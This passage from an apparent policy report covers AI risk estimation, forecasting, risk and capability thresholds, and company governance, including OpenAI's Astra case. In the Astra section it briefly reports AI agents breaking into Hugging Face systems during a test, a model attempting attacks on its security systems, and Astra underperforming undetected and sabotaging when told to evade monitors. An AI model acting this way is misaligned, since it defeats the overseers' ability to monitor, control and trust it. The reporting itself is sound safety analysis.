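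Human experts estimated the changes for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. A full set was 50 such answers. The experts then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and answered again. The procedure follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), whose four-part question reduces overconfidence, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The team's simulation drew all the factors from one expert at a time, so that it didn't mix one person's pessimism about the number of attackers with another's optimism about the damage.

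The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike the number of attackers, have an upper limit of 100%. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for the world with AI that was only a third of the figure for the world without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

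Collecting answers like these takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The other eight scenarios relied on the simulated experts for their AI-related estimates, which one human checked for implausible values.

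With the best models of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, in part because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them anyway because a number for every stage lets specialists find out where they disagree, which a label like "high risk" does not. This is a good reason for researchers to build such models. But the estimates are of little help to an executive who needs to know whether a risk is above or below 3%, because they change tenfold with the choice of estimator.

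A model of biological risk shows how uncertainty builds up along the chain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic. Its six parameters cover how many people have relevant training, what share could succeed in a laboratory, what share would escape detection, what share would try, how likely an attack is to spread, and how many people would die. It puts the annual probability at 0.15% without advanced AI help. It estimates that this would rise to about 1.0% if one trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work and another found that AI produced satisfactory operational plans. The higher figure assumes no additional safeguards and has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

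Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median was 0.1%, rising to 0.6%. The apparent agreement is doubtful because they had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, and some of the individual ranges for particular parameters did not overlap. In the scenario without advanced AI, the group's 90% range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths, the quantity a decision maker would care about most.

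In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate, under different conditions, the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

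Conditional forecasts can supply the separate estimate that each release option needs. Evaluators can test whether a model meets the condition, so the experts only have to estimate what would follow. The experts were much worse at predicting when the condition would hold. Most did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

### Checking the forecasters

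A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score is a common way to measure forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

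Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose 10 of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another gives 20 of the events a 50% chance, and half of them happen, and gives the other 80 a 0% chance, and none of them happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.05, and gives the decision maker a much better idea of which events might happen.

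Questions in forecasting contests usually resolve within months, so a participant can soon build a long record. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its leading forecasters partly for their results in geopolitical tournaments. It is harder to establish whether skill at predicting elections carries over to epidemics.

A laboratory trial offered a partial check. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete biology tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models available in summer 2025. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

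| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The people who knew most about viruses did worst, although the groups were small and the differences uncertain. The trial was also small, and its percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to just under 3 for the uplift ratio. So the trial makes a fivefold uplift very unlikely, at least for those models and tasks, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubled the novices' chances. Newer models could give different results.

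The same 77 people estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately still disagreed widely about outbreak risk, with a median of 0.18% and a middle half from 0.01% to about 0.7%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the convergence may not mean the estimates had become more accurate.

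Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help novices with lab work. A decision maker therefore can't correct expert forecasts by shifting them all in one direction.

### Why rare catastrophes defeat the scoring

Suppose an evaluator says that each release of a model like Larch carries less than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If the true risk were exactly 0.1%, the chance of n harmless releases in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n reaches about 3,000. The evaluator would therefore need roughly 3,000 harmless releases to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 0.1%. Statisticians use the rule of three to approximate this 95% upper limit as 3/n after n trials without the event, so 30 harmless releases would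 show only that the risk is below about 10%.

At one release a week, 3,000 releases would take almost 58 years. They would also have to be independent and equally risky. AI releases are not independent, because companies reuse training methods and safeguards, and one hidden flaw could affect many models. Nor are they equally risky, because each new generation can do things that the previous one could not, so a long harmless record with weaker models is poor evidence about a stronger one.

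A record of harmless releases would also do little to identify the better forecaster. If one evaluator puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% per release and another at 0.01%, then 1,000 releases without a catastrophe favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1. Waiting for a catastrophe would not be an acceptable test, even though a single one would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1.

Evaluators can still test parts of the estimate. Larch's team could predict how many attacks on water utilities will occur next quarter, how many will get past the office network, and what share of testers will break through the new safeguards, and then publish how accurate its predictions were. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust the team's estimates for those stages, but they would not validate the one-in-50 chance that a successful attack costs $1 billion or show that the team had considered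 every way a disaster could happen.

### Reporting the estimate

An evaluator can express this kind of doubt with an interval probability, which gives a range instead of a single figure. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, use the example of a model that may give inaccurate information. An assessor who puts the chance of this at 25% to 50% believes it is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip. The range describes the assessor's beliefs given what they know. It is not a confidence interval from repeated trials, and more test questions will not necessarily narrow it.

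A range is more useful with a statement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. Two reports on Larch could both give 0.04% to 0.9%, one based on ten years of incident records and the other on a single afternoon's discussion. Wilson and colleagues describe schemes that rate such knowledge as strong, moderate or weak, depending on the data, assumptions and methods. A weak rating means that more research could change the answer, and even careful assessors may have to give one if they have little evidence. Evaluators often omit even the simpler kinds of uncertainty. When Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools, 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

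Some evaluators prefer words to numbers. The EU's Code of Practice permits this, and Ziosi and colleagues list the forms it mentions: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or numerical ranges for both probability and damage. They warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. But readers interpret the same words differently, which hides their disagreement. The IPCC tries to prevent this by defining its terms. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the scale on members of the public in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their readings closer to the definitions.

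Another drawback of the IPCC's scale for catastrophic risks is that its lowest standard term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. Larch's 0.05% chance of an attack on hospitals and the two executives' limits of 0.1% and 0.01% all fall in that range, so neither executive could have used a report in those terms to decide whether the risk was within their limit.

A decision maker also needs to know how the evaluators reached their figures. ISED proposes that evaluators report the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainties and limitations, and any conflict of interest. It also proposes that they withhold dangerous technical details, methods for defeating safeguards, and some of the test questions, which developers might otherwise use in training. A government body or the developer may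 see material that is withheld from the public. The minimum list of what to report includes neither a probability of harm nor advice on release, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still leave the decision maker to work out what the test score implies about harm.

### When the range crosses the limit

Suppose Larch's company has decided to accept at most a 0.25% added annual chance of a billion-dollar attack on water supplies. The evaluators report a range of 0.04% to 0.9%, a median of 0.2% and a mean of 0.31%. About 40% of the simulated values exceed the limit.

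Larch passes if the company uses the median but fails if it requires the whole range to lie below the limit. It also fails if the limit comes from Jeffrey's rule, because expected losses depend on the mean. Ziosi and colleagues list several kinds of error that the safety margin in the Code of Practice has to allow for, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, improvements in its abilities after the assessment, and safeguards that users find a way around. The Larch estimate does not yet account for any of these, so the worst plausible figure may be higher than 0.9%.

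The chief executive could ask for more research, and the scenario model shows which research to fund. If the evaluators learned the exact number of attempts, the range would narrow only slightly, to between 0.05% and 0.8%. If they learned exactly how much Larch raises the success rate, it would narrow to between 0.1% and 0.4%. An uplift study would therefore be more useful than better incident records, although the limit might still fall within the range afterwards.

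The company could also limit Larch to vetted firms. If the evaluators are confident that this would remove nine-tenths of the added risk, the range falls to between 0.004% and 0.09%. Their estimates may still differ by a factor of 20, but every value in the range is now below the limit. They can report this comparison without recommending the restricted release, provided someone has asked them to estimate the risk of more than one option.

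## Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance

Larch's company decided to accept at most a 0.25% added annual chance of a billion-dollar attack on water supplies. It chose that limit by weighing possible losses against what customers would gain from the model. If it did this before testing, the evaluators don't have to weigh them again. They estimate the risk and report whether it is over the limit.

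The established risk management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review set the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses a particular risk. One reason is that a launch date puts pressure on judgment. A week before launch, an executive who sees a risk estimate of 0.3% may conclude that it is tolerable. If the company published a limit of 0.25% a year earlier, the executive has to break or change that limit to go ahead, and outsiders can see which.

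The company also needs a rule for applying the limit. Larch's median estimate was below 0.25% and its mean was above, so a company that hasn't specified which one counts will have to make part of the decision after seeing the results. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for approving changes to AI agents already in use. The organisation first declares its decision rule and a ceiling on harm. The evaluator then either settles the question or names the evidence that would settle it. In one experiment, records of 7,200 runs were not enough to decide whether to approve either of two changes, because both changes let an agent try again after a refusal and the records contained no refusals. Rerunning only the affected cases settled both questions. An evaluator comparing a risk with a limit therefore needs to be able to answer "not enough evidence", and the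 company needs to decide beforehand what it will do in that case.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made the first full case for combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold directly defines how much harm is too much, but evaluators can't yet estimate risk reliably. A capability threshold is easier to test but is only an indirect measure of danger. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct part if estimates improve, and that regulators should ultimately set those risk thresholds.

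The water example shows how to get from one to the other. Criminals make 20 serious attempts a year, and one successful attack in 50 costs at least $1 billion. If Larch raises the success rate by Δ, it adds

20 × Δ × 1/50

such disasters a year. To keep this below 0.25%, Δ has to stay below 0.625 percentage points. The success rate without Larch is 1%, so the company can write a capability threshold saying that Larch must not make attackers more than about 1.6 times as successful. An uplift study can test that.

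If gangs later double their attempts to 40 a year, the same uplift produces a 0.5% risk. The company would have to lower the capability threshold to about 1.3 to get back under its limit, even though the model has not changed. A company that had written down only the capability threshold would have no reason to revisit it.

Companies have mostly adopted the capability half of this proposal. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical of what followed. It has "High" thresholds for capabilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and "Critical" ones for capabilities that open a new route to severe harm. By its definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people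 or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no maximum probability for such harm, so a reader can't tell whether the company would accept a 1% chance or only 0.01%.

### Three bands of risk

A single limit also gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already just below it. British industrial safety avoids this by using two limits, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk above the upper limit is intolerable, and the activity cannot go ahead except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable, and the operator mainly has to keep it there. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

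HSE's guideline upper limit for the annual risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. For a single accident that could kill 50 or more people, HSE suggests an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

English courts have held since 1949 that an operator must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a monitoring system for Larch costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion loss from 0.2% to 0.1%. It saves an expected $1 million a year, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under this rule the company would probably still have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. The company could refuse a system that cost $100 million a year for the same reduction in risk.

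Evaluators therefore need to estimate how much each further safeguard would reduce the risk, even after they have shown that Larch is below the upper limit. They would also have much weaker evidence than a factory inspector, who can draw on decades of accident records.

### The acceptance rules in the EU Code

Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company writes its own acceptance criteria and has to justify them. The criteria must take the form of tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company has to define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its model has not reached. Adding risk estimates is optional. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The EU's AI Office oversees this process, but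 the Code doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster.

Because a company must define a tier it has not yet reached, it always has to say what it would treat as more dangerous than its present model. It can still set that tier far above its present model.

The safety margin has to account for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, as well as for missed abilities, later changes to the model and weak safeguards. A company's forecasting record should therefore affect how much risk it accepts. Suppose Larch's evaluators have estimated comparable risks at half their true level. To stay within 0.25%, Larch should accept only an estimate of 0.125% or less. If it also thinks that users who get round the safeguards could double the remaining risk, the limit falls to about 0.06%. Another company could defend a much smaller margin, because the Code doesn't specify its size.

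Signatories must decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, but the Code gives no formula for combining the individual risks. If Larch carries a 0.2% annual chance of each of three independent disasters, each is under a 0.25% limit, but the chance of at least one is about 0.6%. The disasters may not be independent, since one trick for bypassing safeguards could enable all three. That would make it less likely that at least one happens, but more likely that several happen together. A company that checks only whether each risk is under 0.25% will miss both the higher combined risk and the chance of several disasters happening together.

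A company can also keep separate rules for its own purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers its models under the AI Act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in force and may define catastrophic risk differently.

### The Critical designation of Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

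On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and spent the next few weeks collecting more evidence.

*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.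 On a hardened operating system, it gave an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but someone still had to decide whether it met a threshold that refers to "many" critical systems. The framework leaves that decision to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and in this case OpenAI chose the more restrictive classification.

OpenAI's framework permits the release of a model rated Critical once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3. To guard against criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more attempts to bypass its restrictions. It refused 91.5% of them in testing, compared with 59% for Sol. Other systems screen requests and monitor for abuse, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it considers risky. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities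 to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

The company also had to guard against Astra causing harm without a malicious user. Earlier in the summer, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found out only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls that followed, including encrypting the model's files, alignment tests it must pass before internal use, and monitors that alert staff who can stop its work. OpenAI also built a test designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding security systems. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

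These results show that Astra had better safeguards than Sol, but not how much risk remained. The 91.5% figure is an average over a set of test prompts, and an attacker would keep looking for the prompts that work. Other defences would have to stop the attack, and *Path to Astra* gives no figure for how often an attack would get past all of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Without that instruction, it was less likely than Sol to break security rules, but this is reassuring only if the tests resemble the situations it will meet.

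The framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more selective response. The company stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models for two weeks. It continued smaller training runs but kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28 after putting new requirements in place.

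OpenAI set the capability threshold more than a year in advance, but it decided which safeguards were sufficient while a nearly finished model was on hold. It had expected to update its 2025 framework before any model reached Critical, yet on August 18 it still described that update as future work. OpenAI arguably followed the rule, since it specified the safeguards, stopped the work that lacked them, and resumed when they were ready.

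### Vague words and inconclusive tests

Words like "many" and "sufficiently" leave room for a company to decide late, but precise wording has drawbacks too. One measurable condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself is a full generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anyone with the company's records could check this, but only after the company had spent months in the situation that the threshold is supposed to warn about. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to check.

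Two companies with the same precise threshold could still respond in opposite ways to an inconclusive test. Suppose Larch's company requires extra safeguards if the model can break into at least 60% of small-business networks. On 40 test networks, 17 successes or fewer would put the whole 95% confidence interval below 60%, and 31 or more would put all of it above. Larch broke into 26, so the result is inconclusive. A company that adds the safeguards only if evaluators prove that the model has crossed the threshold would not add them here, but one that adds them unless evaluators can rule that out would.

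The problem is worse because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI acknowledges in its framework. The safer default is to act when evaluators cannot rule out a capability, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. But some harmless models will then get expensive safeguards, and as models improve, evaluators may be able to rule out very little.

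### Allowing for rivals

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its own safeguards only if that does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

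One reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already get what they need elsewhere, strict limits on Astra may frustrate defenders while preventing few attacks. But a company may be more protective than a careless rival and still provide little protection. The condition about overall risk also depends on the date from which the increase is measured. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a disaster, compared with the models already on the market. All five stay under a 0.25-point limit, yet together they add a full percentage point. To prevent this, they would have to measure the increase from the same date, before any of the releases, and share one limit.

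### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

A company can also rewrite its limits. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that automatic pause in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

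Anthropic explained in its announcement that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and that tests could not establish whether some models close to a threshold had crossed it. Governments had also been slower to act than the company had hoped. Some protections that the old policy would eventually have required, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Perrigo (2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*) that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. On this view, if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

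Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation organisation METR, told Perrigo that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. He welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that, without fixed trigger points, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. A promise to pause also matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and outsiders who relied on its promise may now expect other commitments to give way under similar pressure.

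Anthropic's reasons support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to rewrite a threshold or decide which way doubtful cases should go, but a company could do either and keep its commitment to pause. Competition is a reason to drop that commitment, even if the tests are perfect. Whether it is a good reason depends largely on how rivals would respond. A pause by Anthropic would add little safety if they carried on unchanged, but if they would slow down too, or if governments would step in, Anthropic has given up something valuable.

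Delays continued after the automatic pause ended. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei also called for a "speed limit" on AI development. But a company that delays at its own discretion also decides when to resume, and an evaluator has no agreed limit to compare the model with.

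### Limits shared across companies

If a careful company falls behind when it stops alone, companies could agree to stop at the same point. They would need a measure that means the same thing at every company. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower score.

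Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the perplexity figures for OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest ones. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token has risen from 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

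A perplexity limit is less directly tied to harm than a capability threshold, because the score does not show whether a model can attack a power grid or design a virus. Its generality is also its appeal, because companies write capability thresholds for dangers they have thought of, while a limit on general progress could stop a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has predicted.

The most immediate difficulty is comparing companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their averages per token are 1.0 and 0.65, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. OpenAI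 staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right, since companies could divide the total by the number of characters instead.

Other objections are harder to address. Replying to that post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could make a model's perplexity worse while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agrees with Stein-Perlman that a limit on this first stage of training is not enough. Later training can make a model much more capable without changing the score the limit uses. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies use new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to show it is safe to resume.

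In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not set that limit, name anyone to check compliance, or provide a penalty for breaking it.

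Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate for now, though a limit tied to monitoring could become demanding. OpenAI had already found Astra harder to monitor than the model before it, so companies that adopted such a limit would soon have to agree on how much monitoring is enough. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not propose how society would decide.

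## Who decides inside AI companies

Someone has to apply even a precise limit, and at an AI company that person is usually an executive. Most large developers publish a safety framework that names who reviews the evidence and who approves a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early frameworks from three companies. All three had set conditions for halting development and deployment, but they had only said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. Later frameworks are more specific.

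The table covers four companies. OpenAI's framework is still in force, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised theirs since the versions shown.

| Company and document | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Company staff, and outside evaluators for some models | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
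| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025 version) | Company staff, with some outside testing | Experts inside and outside the company | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | No separate step, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision before it takes effect |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version) | Company staff, with some outside testing | Staff who prepare the response plan and safety case | Corporate review councils | Nobody named |
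| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Company staff | Staff who write the deployment recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named |

### How advice reaches OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.

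If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk, and any weaknesses in the evidence. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.

Under these rules, Larch's testers could report the evidence without judging whether the risk was acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group would have to judge whether a residual risk of 1% to 5% was low enough, and its members would have to use their own standard because the framework sets no maximum probability of harm. They would consider the model's abilities, the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose, but the framework doesn't list the benefits of release as a factor. That makes it hard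 to know what the group means by a sufficiently small risk, since a risk worth taking for a cure may not be worth taking for a slightly better chatbot.

Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designated person, can weigh those benefits, makes the final decision, and accepts any residual risk. It can reject the group's recommendation or decide without waiting for one, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

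Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles any question the group can't. A member who keeps recommending against releases therefore depends on the people who wanted those releases for reappointment. The group has to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when two safeguards work equally well and one is less disruptive, but it could discourage a member from proposing a long delay on weak evidence.

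The people who set the thresholds and those who run the tests also overlap. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness whose duties included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. Someone who knows the tests well can set thresholds that are possible to check. But the same person may find it awkward to report that a model has crossed a threshold they chose, and may easily decide that the threshold was wrong instead.

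### What the August 2026 announcement changed

When Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI announced it would update its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered the original version, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that OpenAI's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see."

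Since then, OpenAI has described changes only to monitoring, containment and safety documentation, and it has not announced moving the final decision away from leadership. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, found that the framework still dated from April 2025 and didn't mention the company's new structure. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the Safety Advisory Group still reviews decisions and the board committee still oversees them.

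OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under it, staff document why a model's risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees this for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a deployment.

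Not For Private Gain points out that breaking the newer framework can bring penalties under California law, but only the older framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. If leadership began to bypass the group, it isn't clear that a regulator could intervene.

### The board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the executives. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Under conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated for the restructuring, the committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, and the company's directors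 may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions.

The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said there had been no pushback. This is the best public evidence that people outside OpenAI's management can delay a release. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders can't judge whether it stepped in at the right times.

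Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the two newest ran companies that were prominent OpenAI customers. Committee members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A part-time director with no staff can refuse to approve a model but will learn about most problems only if management reports them.

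### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

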